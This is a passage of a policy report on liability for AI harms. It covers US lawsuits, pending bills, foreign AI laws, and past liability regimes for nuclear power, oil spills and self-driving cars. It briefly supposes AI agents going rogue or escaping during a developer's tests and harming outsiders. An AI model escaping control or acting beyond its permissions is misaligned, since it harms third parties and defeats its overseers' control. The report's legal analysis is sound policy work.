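The administration has tried to fill some of these gaps with warnings. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but did not specify what would happen to a company that refused. In late September AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. Trump called them "morally binding", but they give nobody a right to sue.

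### What courts have decided so far

The claim that existing law is enough is also a prediction about how courts will handle AI cases. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits as one of the main ways to get redress in the near term, because Congress is moving slowly. Courts have issued few rulings so far, and most concern people who used an AI product, not strangers it harmed.

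The most important case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that she treated the chatbot app as a product because the claims rested on defects in its design, such as a missing age check, and not on the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and she let claims against Google proceed.

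The ruling let the case go on but did not find the app defective. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided that question and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow it but don't have to. *Garcia* would support a claim by the patient in the ibuprofen example that the chatbot lacked a safeguard for medical questions, but it would give less support to a claim that one sentence was wrong.

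Later suits rely on the same theory. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California state court for negligence and for selling a defective product. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that November. None has yet produced an appellate ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. The Future of Life Institute still described the courts as unsure in July 2026, and in October Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents.

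Existing law has worked best where the AI is inside a physical product, because nobody has to argue about whether something like a car is a product. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides while a driver was using the company's Autopilot system. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. Old statutes can also apply to AI software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a company selling software for screening job applicants could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed a nationwide group of older applicants to join the age claim.

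A defamation case in Georgia shows the limits of fault liability. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. The case had other weaknesses, since the journalist never believed the story, but it suggests how a careful developer could defend itself.

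This record includes no case of the kind that worries Hawley, Trahan and Weil, in which an AI agent harms somebody who never used it. The administration could be right that existing law is enough there too. If more cases end like *Garcia*, with a confidential settlement after one early ruling, some victims will be paid but courts won't have settled what the law requires.

### After the November 2026 elections

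Democrats won control of both houses in November and take over in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight of AI companies and advises them to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, which must match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

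The Democrats' gains help the CLAIM Act and Cantwell's framework most, because both came from the minority party. The two earliest bills are losing their sponsors, since Lummis and Durbin decided not to run again. All bills lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January, so someone would have to reintroduce even the AI LEAD Act.

Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks this could push legislators who want heavy regulation towards a lighter law. A liability bill might have a better chance with the president than a licensing scheme, because its sponsors could say it would make Bessent's statement true. If Trump vetoed it, he would have to explain why creators should be liable for what they build but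 not under a law that ensures this. His allies could answer, as before, that the courts already ensure it.

The dispute over state law also continues. On 2 December Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argued that Congress, not the states, must take decisive action because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Democrats who want a federal law will have to decide how much state law they would give up for it. Trahan's two drafts gave very different answers within four months.

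Cruz had left open the possibility of a committee vote during the lame-duck session. As of 5 December, with less than a month left in the old Congress, there were no public reports of a committee vote or of a vote in either house on an AI liability bill.

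## Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Asia

Outside the EU and the United States, few governments have proposed special liability rules for AI. Brazil and Vietnam wrote such rules into general AI bills. Brazil's Senate removed the strictest part and sent the rest to the Chamber of Deputies, while Vietnam enacted its rule. In China, only legal scholars have drafted such rules. The main AI bills and laws of Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan left compensation to ordinary law.

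| Country | Rule on compensation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Strict liability for high-risk AI and presumed fault for the rest | The Senate dropped both in 2024 but kept a reversed burden of proof; the bill is in the Chamber |
| Vietnam | Strict liability for businesses that deploy high-risk AI | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| China | Liability articles in scholars' drafts | The government has not adopted the drafts |
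| Canada | None in the AI bill | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | None; the Law Commission is reviewing product liability | Review began in 2025 |
| South Korea | None in the AI Basic Act | Act in force since January 2026 |
| Japan | None in the AI promotion act | Act in force since September 2025 |

### How Brazil's Senate rewrote the liability chapter

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, using a text drafted by a committee of jurists that the Senate had set up to write an AI law. *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026) compares the jurists' liability chapter with the one now before Congress. The jurists' version would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessively risky systems strictly liable, each paying in proportion to its part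 in the damage. For all other systems, courts would presume fault unless the company proved that it had been careful. Consumers would keep their existing rights.

A May 2024 version of the Brazilian Senate's AI bill still imposed strict liability for high-risk systems. Idec (2024), a consumer group, wanted strict liability to cover all AI systems, with each company liable for the full damages. It pointed out that Brazil's Consumer Defence Code already imposes strict liability in consumer relationships.

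The committee's chair, Carlos Viana, postponed the vote indefinitely that July. He wanted to go through the text point by point and vote after the October municipal elections, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments. The party groups then made a deal, the committee approved the bill without a recorded vote, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024).

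By then the strict liability rule and the general presumption of fault had gone. The chapter now has five articles:

- Article 35 leaves consumers' claims to the Consumer Defence Code.
- Article 36 leaves other claims to the Civil Code and special laws. In choosing between strict and fault liability, the judge must consider how autonomous and how risky the system is, and who the parties are.
- Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove her case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively onerous.
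- Article 38 keeps companies liable for damage during officially supervised trials.
- Article 39 preserves liability rules in special laws, such as those on medical or environmental harm.

Mulholland argues that the chapter mostly restates the obvious. Strict liability for systems labelled high-risk would have given companies a reason to assess and document risks in advance, and the Senate removed that incentive. It also left judges to work out the rules one case at a time. She describes a São Paulo case in which a professional announcer claimed that a shopping centre's advertisement had used an AI imitation of his voice. The first judge dismissed the claim because the voice was synthetic. In October 2024 the appeal court overturned that decision and ordered an expert comparison of the voices, but it had to rely on general principles to set a standard of care for businesses that use generative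 AI.

Other Brazilian scholars have more confidence in judges. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, whom Mulholland cites, argued in 2019 that new questions about AI do not necessarily need new rules, because courts can usually interpret existing ones to fit.

The criticism that the chapter only restates existing law is fair for Articles 35 and 39 but not for Article 37. Under certain conditions, Article 37 reverses the burden of proof for both fault and causation, which goes further than the presumptions in the EU's AI Liability Directive. Mulholland herself counts it as an advance, but objects that the bill doesn't define how difficult proof must be for the article to apply, so victims who can afford technical experts may find it easier to invoke.

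In Brazil, the patient whose pharmacy chatbot told her that she could take ibuprofen would lose little from the Senate's changes. She is a consumer, so the pharmacy is already strictly liable for a defective service, and Article 37 would help her prove the defect and the causal link. The rejected job applicant would lose much more, because the jurists classed recruitment software as high-risk, which would have made the employer strictly liable. Under the Senate's text, her claim would depend on how a judge weighs the criteria in Article 36.

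Mulholland suspects that the change served companies opposed to stricter liability, and refers to the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it. She infers this from the text and documents no lobbying. She also acknowledges that legislators may have preferred to keep AI within the codes that Brazilian judges already knew. The Consumer Defence Code is generous enough that senators could drop the special rule and still tell voters that strict liability protected consumers.

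### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Brazil's Senate sent Bill 2338/2023 to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur (Congresso em Foco, *Regulação da IA avança*, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

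Ribeiro's report was still unfinished in June 2026. Motta ruled out a vote that week. He also mentioned other bills blocking the agenda and the need to talk to the Senate, which would have to consider any changes the Chamber made (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the October general election.

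The most visible dispute in 2026 was about copyright. The bill would make AI developers pay the owners of works they use, and Congress's advisory council on the media debated payments to journalists and other content producers on 3 August, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). Neither Viana nor Motta cited liability as a reason for the delays.

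Meanwhile, in June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill that would give consumers rights concerning AI, including human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). Its duties of transparency and review resemble those that American states passed in place of liability.

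The broad bill was still in the Chamber in early November, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). Ribeiro discussed AI governance at a forum in Brasília on 25 November (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo Ribeiro debate governança da inteligência artificial e cibersegurança durante fórum*, 2026). The bill should not lapse when the legislature ends, because the Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from the usual shelving. Brazil's special strict liability rule has therefore failed, at least for now, but the bill that once contained it is still alive.

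### Canada's bill had fines but no right to sue

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was almost entirely regulatory, though it often appears in lists of failed AI liability laws. The government introduced it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten federal privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased output, keep records, and notify the minister if material harm was likely.

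The heaviest penalties were criminal. One offence covered making an AI system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious injury or substantial property damage, or while being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred. A company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater, and the money would have gone to the state.

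Victims could not sue under the AI part of the bill, although the privacy part included a private right of action. The Canadian constitution partly explains the difference, because tort law belongs mostly to the provinces. The federal government can attach a right to sue to a federal scheme, but it cannot rewrite the general law of negligence for AI.

Critics complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing the act and had left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed extensive amendments in late 2023. The House of Commons industry committee was still reviewing the bill on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. The bill lapsed because prorogation ends all government bills that have not passed.

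Since the general election that April, Parliament can no longer pick up the bill where it left off and would have to start again with a new one. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. The bill's failure is weak evidence that legislators resist AI liability rules, because nobody in the federal government had proposed any.

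### The United Kingdom's review of ordinary law

The British government has not proposed a general liability rule for AI either. Parliament has legislated for self-driving cars, but the AI bill that the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced in 2023 and again in 2025 was mainly about creating a regulator.

The most relevant work comes from the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales. Its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, made no proposals but considered how the autonomy and opacity of AI systems could leave nobody liable for a harm. It also raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that a victim could sue the system itself.

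In September 2025 the Law Commission added a review of product liability to its programme. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which still follows the EU directive it implemented, defines a product as goods or electricity, so it seldom covers software by itself. The review could lead Britain to include software, as the EU has since done. The commission consults the public before it makes recommendations, and ministers then decide whether to put a bill to Parliament.

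If the review extends the 1987 act to software, people injured by AI will be much better protected, even without a special rule for AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement that English law can already deal with AI harms gives ministers a reason not to go further.

### General AI laws in South Korea and Japan

South Korea was one of the first places after the EU to adopt a dedicated AI law, according to Conventus Law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it requires operators of "high-impact" systems and developers of very large models to manage risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

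Korea's AI act contains no rules on compensation. Injured people rely on the Civil Code, which generally requires fault, and on the Product Liability Act, which Korea strengthened for all products in 2018. A court now presumes a defect and a causal link if the victim shows that she was using the product normally, that the damage came from something within the maker's control, and that such damage doesn't ordinarily happen without a defect. The EU later took a similar approach in its new Product Liability Directive. But the Korean Product Liability Act covers movable goods, so its application to software by itself is doubtful.

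Japan's AI promotion act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, is milder still. It sets up a government headquarters for AI policy and asks businesses to cooperate, but contains no fines. Ministers can investigate serious violations of people's rights and offer guidance. In February 2025, a government study group had recommended that Japan deal with AI risks mainly through existing laws and companies' voluntary efforts, and make new rules only where these were not enough. Its reasoning resembled the competitiveness argument in Brussels, but Japan applied it before anyone had proposed a liability bill. Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 also covers only movable goods.

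### China's scholars' drafts

Two groups of Chinese scholars have published complete drafts of an AI law, both with chapters on legal liability. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released the first version of its *Model AI Law* in August 2023, and another group, led by law professors, issued a *Scholars' Draft* in March 2024. The *Model AI Law* would make a developer or provider pay for damage unless it could prove that it was not at fault. Its second version would also reduce or remove liability for those who offer free, open-source models and have a proper compliance system. American legislators have put easier claims for victims and a safe harbour for open models in competing bills, rather than combining them as this draft does.

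Neither draft has official status. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025, and did not publicly explain the omission. The government had been regulating AI through narrower measures, such as its 2023 rules on generative AI services, and may have seen little need for a single law that would soon be out of date. In October 2025 the national legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article that promises support for AI research and better monitoring of risks but doesn't address compensation.

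Courts have begun to decide AI liability cases without special legislation. In January 2026, Chinese media reported a Hangzhou Internet Court case as the country's first over an AI "hallucination". A chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court rejected his claim. It treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove that the company was at fault, and it held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. Under a presumption of fault like the academy's, the company would have had to prove that it was not at fault.

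### Vietnam's strict liability for deployers

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025. Article 29, as translated in Việt Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, requires anyone who causes damage by violating the law to pay compensation under ordinary civil law. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has managed, operated and used it according to the rules, the deployer must still compensate the injured party.

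The second rule is strict liability, which makes a hospital pay damages even if it has complied with every rule. This is the opposite of the safe harbour in Illinois's SB 3444.

Suppose a hospital in Hanoi uses a diagnostic model exactly as instructed, and the model misses a tumour. If the model counts as high-risk, the patient does not have to prove that the doctors or the developer were careless, but she must show that the model's mistake harmed her. Article 29 gives her no presumption of causation and no access to the records. Article 28 makes companies hand over logs, training data and technical files to state inspectors, who must publish their conclusions. An inspection might therefore produce evidence for her, but she cannot order one.

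The hospital can avoid liability only if the patient intentionally caused all of the damage, or in cases of force majeure or emergency. If somebody hacks the system, the hacker is liable, and the deployer or provider shares that liability if it was at fault for letting the hacker in.

The law is much more lenient toward developers. After paying, the hospital may ask the developer or provider for reimbursement "if there is an agreement between the parties". A large foreign developer that sells on standard terms has little reason to agree. The AI LEAD Act in the US Senate instead puts the developer first in line to pay. Vietnam's rule is therefore a weak precedent for making frontier developers pay. It also may not cover an agent that escapes during a developer's own tests, because the strict rule applies to deployers.

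Several things made Vietnam's rule easier to pass than its equivalents elsewhere. The wording was familiar, since the exceptions closely follow Article 601 of the Civil Code, which already makes the owners of cars, power systems and other "sources of extreme danger" liable even when they are not at fault. The Communist Party controls the National Assembly and had made AI a priority. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* also says that legal uncertainty was holding up many AI projects. The European Commission had also cited legal uncertainty in arguing for its directive, but it had to persuade 27 governments.

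Vietnam also softened, or at least postponed, some of the law's other sanctions. An earlier draft set fines of up to 2 percent of a company's annual revenue in severe cases, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. Article 29 of the final law sets no amount and leaves the details to the government.

The law took effect on 1 March 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so courts have had little time to apply it. Companies whose systems were already running have until March 2027 to meet their "compliance obligations", or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The text leaves unclear whether those obligations include the duty to compensate. If they do, the patient in Hanoi could not use the strict rule against a hospital with an older system until September 2027.

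## Liability regimes that did pass for other hazards

Vietnam's lawmakers based their AI liability rule on an older one for cars and power systems. Other legislatures have passed special liability rules for hazards such as nuclear power, oil spills, defective products and self-driving cars. The nuclear law passed with little argument, while the oil spill law took 15 years to pass. An EU proposal on liability for services failed in the 1990s, much as the AI Liability Directive did in 2025.

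### Nuclear power: the Price–Anderson Act of 1957

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Electric utilities and reactor makers wanted a limit on their liability first, because one accident could have bankrupted them and insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, published a study that estimated the worst accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage.

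Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957 with little controversy, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. Reactor owners had to buy private insurance, which at first covered about $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 percent of the property damage in the worst case considered by a 1957 federal study. In return, victims got a guaranteed source of money. In 1966 Congress also required reactor owners to waive most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims of such releases no longer had to prove fault.

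The government's share fell as insurers offered more cover. A White House memo in the Ford Presidential Library put it at $435 million by the mid-1970s, with private insurers covering the other $125 million. Congress then replaced the government's guarantee for large reactors with a scheme in which their owners insure one another. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers:

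1. The plant's owner must have $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
3. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the limit to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether victims get more. The act does not specify where the money would come from.

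If a reactor accident caused $5 billion in damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners nationwide would split the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. Owners cannot be charged more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait two years for the last of the money.

The private layer is cheap. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has reached the second layer.

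Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims less, or more slowly. The cap does lower the industry's costs, but without the shared fund, victims of a large accident would be suing one utility that had just lost its main asset. Some public interest groups supported renewing the act in the 1980s for this reason.

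### Oil spills: the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

In 1970, after large spills off England and California, Congress made spillers liable for cleanup costs up to fixed limits. No general federal law compensated people such as fishermen who lost income. A House committee held its first hearings on such a law in 1975 and approved a bill in every Congress after that. The full House passed a bill in five of them, but none became law. The chief obstacle was preemption, according to *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones 1989), an account by the North Carolina Democrat who chaired the committee.

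The House bills typically replaced state liability laws with one national system, which would have been simpler for oil and shipping companies. Coastal states wanted to keep their own laws and cleanup funds. The Senate sided with the states, and in 1986 it passed a bill that left state laws in place and put no limit on shipowners' liability. The House committee had rejected unlimited liability for cleanup ten years earlier because it thought nobody would insure such liability.

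More spills did not end the deadlock. In December 1976 the tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground near Nantucket and spilled about 8.5 million gallons. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million gallons off France. By 1980 Congress was more worried about toxic waste, after residents of the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State found they were living on a chemical dump. Legislators added the oil provisions to a hazardous waste bill, then dropped them to get that bill passed. In 1986 Congress enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to finance an oil spill fund, but did not pass the law needed to start collecting it.

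Jones introduced his bill again on 16 March 1989, according to the US ocean agency NOAA. Eight days later the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. In June his committee still voted 26 to 16 to override state liability laws. In November the full House voted to let states keep stricter laws (Los Angeles Times, *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*). President George H. W. Bush signed the act on 18 August 1990, nearly 17 months after the spill, although both parties, the industry and environmental groups had agreed that a law was necessary (Mulkern 2010, *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill*).

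The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes shipowners strictly liable for cleanup and damage, up to a limit. For large tankers the original limit was the greater of $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million, according to Environment Hawai`i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. A tanker the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, at about 95,000 gross tons, would have had a limit of about $114 million. Cleaning up the *Exxon Valdez* spill cost more than $2 billion in the first two years. The limit does not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. A fund financed by a tax on oil covers up to $1 billion per spill of the costs the owner does not pay.

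Oil and shipping companies therefore failed to get state liability laws preempted, but they kept a cap on their federal liability. The act preserves each state's power to impose "any additional liability or requirements" (quoted in a court opinion on Justia). Shipowners must also prove that they can pay up to the federal limit. The mutual associations that insure most of the world's ships refused to issue the necessary guarantees, so new specialist companies sold them instead. The prediction that nobody would provide cover was wrong for limited liability, but this outcome did not test the committee's earlier worry about unlimited liability.

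### Defective products: the EU directive of 1985

From the late 1950s until 1961, European companies sold thalidomide as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Their parents struggled to prove negligence, because the makers could argue that their testing was normal for the time.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive relating to the approximation of the laws* (1976) would have made manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, even for defects nobody could have discovered at the time of sale. National governments adopted the directive nearly nine years later, on 25 July 1985. A British minister told Parliament the next day that the governments had disagreed for years about a defence for undiscoverable defects and about caps on liability (Hansard (1985)).

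The directive needed unanimous support, so each of the ten governments had a veto. They resolved the dispute by leaving some of the rules to each country. Manufacturers could use the defence for undiscoverable defects unless a government removed it from its national law. A government could also cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, at no less than 70 million ecus, the European currency unit of the time. Farm produce was exempt unless a government chose to include it, until the EU brought it under the directive in 1999, after the mad cow disease crisis.

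A court summary in Legal Guide's *Product Liability II* describes the result as strict but "not absolute liability". In countries that kept the defence, victims of another drug like thalidomide could still lose their case if its maker proved that no test available at the time would have revealed the danger. The directive did not require manufacturers to buy insurance, so they relied on ordinary liability policies. The new Product Liability Directive is now replacing the old one.

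### Self-driving cars: the UK's act of 2018

British drivers must have insurance that covers people they injure. If a car drives itself, there may be no driver to blame, and the victim would have to sue the manufacturer. The government wanted to close this gap before self-driving cars arrived, and to attract investment in them. The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible.

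If a self-driving taxi runs a red light in Leeds and breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist only has to prove that the taxi caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer pays her and may then sue the manufacturer, but it must prove the defect or negligence that she would otherwise have had to prove. An insurer with engineers, lawyers and hundreds of similar claims is much better placed to do this. If it fails, it can spread the cost over its customers' premiums.

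The insurer can reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame. Its policy may also exclude injuries to an insured person who altered the software against the policy's terms, or who failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. Goudkamp points out in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that the act does not specify what data the car must record or who must hand it over. Without that data, an insurer may struggle to recover anything from the manufacturer.

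When Parliament passed the liability rules, no car on sale in Britain could trigger them. Goudkamp reports that legislators changed the rules only slightly, and that outside groups cared more about the other half of the act, which covered charging electric cars. The government had considered making all injured people claim from their own insurers, whatever kind of car hit them, but decided that this would be "too disruptive and costly". The scheme it chose requires car owners to buy the same kind of insurance as before and creates no new liability for manufacturers.

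### Services: the EU proposal that failed

In December 1990 the European Commission proposed a directive on injuries and property damage caused by defective services. It would have kept fault liability but made suppliers prove that they had been careful, and it would have barred them from limiting their liability by contract. Consumer groups mostly supported the proposal, and two committees of the European Parliament responded favourably.

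The professions that would have had to pay strongly opposed the proposal, according to Papathanasiou's Oxford doctoral thesis on it, *The Law and Policy of Regulating the European Internal Market* (2011). In July 1991 the EU's Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, rejected it by 67 votes to 62. The committee thought it too radical a change to national legal systems. Britain's Institute of Directors, a business lobby, argued that the Commission had not shown that different national rules distorted trade.

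The Commission expected insurance premiums to rise only slightly, but a committee of British insurers expected a larger increase in their risk. The proposal did not require anyone to buy insurance, which surprised the Economic and Social Committee.

The directive covered so many activities that it was hard to predict whom it would affect. In 1991 a British MP asked what it would mean for volunteer mountain rescue teams. The government answered that the draft exempted public safety services and that it was trying to extend the exemption to volunteers (Hansard 1991).

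In December 1992 EU leaders meeting in Edinburgh put the proposed directive on a list of texts to be rewritten in less detail. Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty that June, and the leaders wanted to show that the EU would leave more to national governments. Parliament gave its opinion in January 1993, according to Parltrack's *Protection of consumers*, and its legal affairs committee eventually asked for a new proposal. In June 1994 the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal and promised to consult on a replacement, but it never proposed one. Greece wrote a version of the directive into national law that year, either because it had assumed the directive would pass or because it wanted a complete consumer code.

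Papathanasiou suspects that the Commission may have given up the proposal to show restraint. The AI Liability Directive ended similarly, and it too concerned fault and followed a stricter law on products.

### What helped the successful laws to pass

| Law or proposal | Who wanted it | What triggered it | What industry got | Who insures the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price–Anderson Act, 1957 | Government, utilities and reactor makers | Plans for private reactors | A cap and a government guarantee | Private insurers, then the government; now reactor owners jointly |
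| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Coastal legislators and environmental groups | The *Exxon Valdez* spill | Caps and a shared fund | Specialist insurers, with the fund behind them |
| Product liability directive, 1985 | The Commission and consumer groups | Thalidomide | An optional defence and optional caps | Manufacturers' ordinary insurers |
| Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, 2018 | The British government | The expected arrival of self-driving cars | No new liability for manufacturers; insurers can recover costs | Motor insurers |
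| Services directive, proposed 1990 | The Commission and consumer groups | The Commission's consumer programme | Almost nothing | Suppliers' own insurers, if they had any |

#### Disaster

Disasters are a common explanation for such laws. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in *Natural Resources & Environment*, describes a pattern of crisis followed by legislation and cites Love Canal and the 1984 Bhopal gas leak as other examples. But the nuclear and self-driving car laws passed without a disaster. In both cases the government wanted a new industry to grow and saw unsettled liability as an obstacle. Legislators needed a disaster mainly to pass laws that made existing industries pay more.

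Disasters do not always lead to laws. Congress failed to act after several large oil spills between 1976 and 1979, and Love Canal diverted its attention from oil. The *Exxon Valdez* spill led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 partly because it polluted American shores and partly because a worked-out bill was ready. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers and released about 12 times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*, but Congress did not raise the act's $75 million limit on damages for offshore platforms. BP had promised to pay more than the limit, which probably made a change seem less urgent.

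#### A bargain with industry

All four successful laws gave industry something, but what companies received varied greatly. Reactor makers got what they had asked for. Oil companies got a cap but not the single national rule they preferred. The services directive would have increased suppliers' liability and restricted their freedom to limit it by contract, with no cap or fund in exchange.

Whether a liability law passes seems to depend less on how strict it is than on the bargain around it. The 1985 directive passed even though it abolished the need to prove fault and required every government's consent, while the services directive failed despite keeping fault as the basis of liability and needing only a qualified majority. A bargain is also easier to strike when industry needs the law. Utilities would not build reactors without Price–Anderson, whereas surgeons and builders were already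 working and had no reason to want a new directive.

#### Insurability

Each successful law also had a plausible plan for who would pay. The British act used insurance that car owners already had to buy. For nuclear accidents and oil spills, legislators capped liability at an amount that insurers, the industry or the government could cover, which left the worst cases partly unpaid.

A liability cap also leaves a company with little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the most it could have to pay, and the prospect of bankruptcy has the same effect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that insurers can partly correct this by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover reckless ones. But insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout thinks insurers do the most good where a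 rare catastrophe would hurt outsiders, since customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and would benefit from more demand for such insurance, but his argument rests on an older literature about many industries.

#### Clear victims

Thalidomide's victims were children whom newspapers could photograph, and the *Exxon Valdez* put Alaskan fishermen out of work. The services directive would have helped people injured by many kinds of businesses, who had nothing else in common and did not campaign together. Visible victims mattered less for Price–Anderson because powerful companies asked for it.

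Knowing in advance who will be liable may matter just as much. A nuclear plant has a licensed owner, a tanker has a registered owner, and a British self-driving car has an insurer. By contrast, even the minister answering questions about the services directive could not say for certain whether it would cover mountain rescuers.

### How far five cases can go

These cases are not enough to show that any of the four conditions is necessary, because they are well-known laws and there is only one failure to compare them with. A broader search would probably find bills that offered industry a generous bargain and still failed, but historians seldom study such bills. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of four overlapping conditions, especially when the laws come from different countries and decades.

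The "bargain" condition is particularly hard to test, because almost every law that passes contains some concession to its opponents. Finding a concession in a law that passed proves little unless similar bills without one failed. Papathanasiou adds that it is difficult to establish why a proposal failed politically, and relies on published documents rather than interviews or private papers.

The best evidence comes from following the oil spill bill from 1988 to 1990. It kept the same main House sponsor and much the same purpose, but the *Exxon Valdez* spill changed its prospects and the House's vote on state law. It is fairly safe to say that the spill helped the bill pass, though this does not show that a spill would lead to a law if nobody had already prepared a bill.

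Whether a proposal counts as stalled also depends on when somebody looks. The product liability directive would have counted as stalled in 1984, after eight years, and so would the oil spill bill in 1988, after 13 years of failure. The European Parliament asked for special liability rules for robots and AI in February 2017, so that effort is nearly ten years old, younger than the oil spill bill was when it passed. But nobody has revived the services directive in the 32 years since its withdrawal.

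## Proposals to make frontier developers liable for catastrophes

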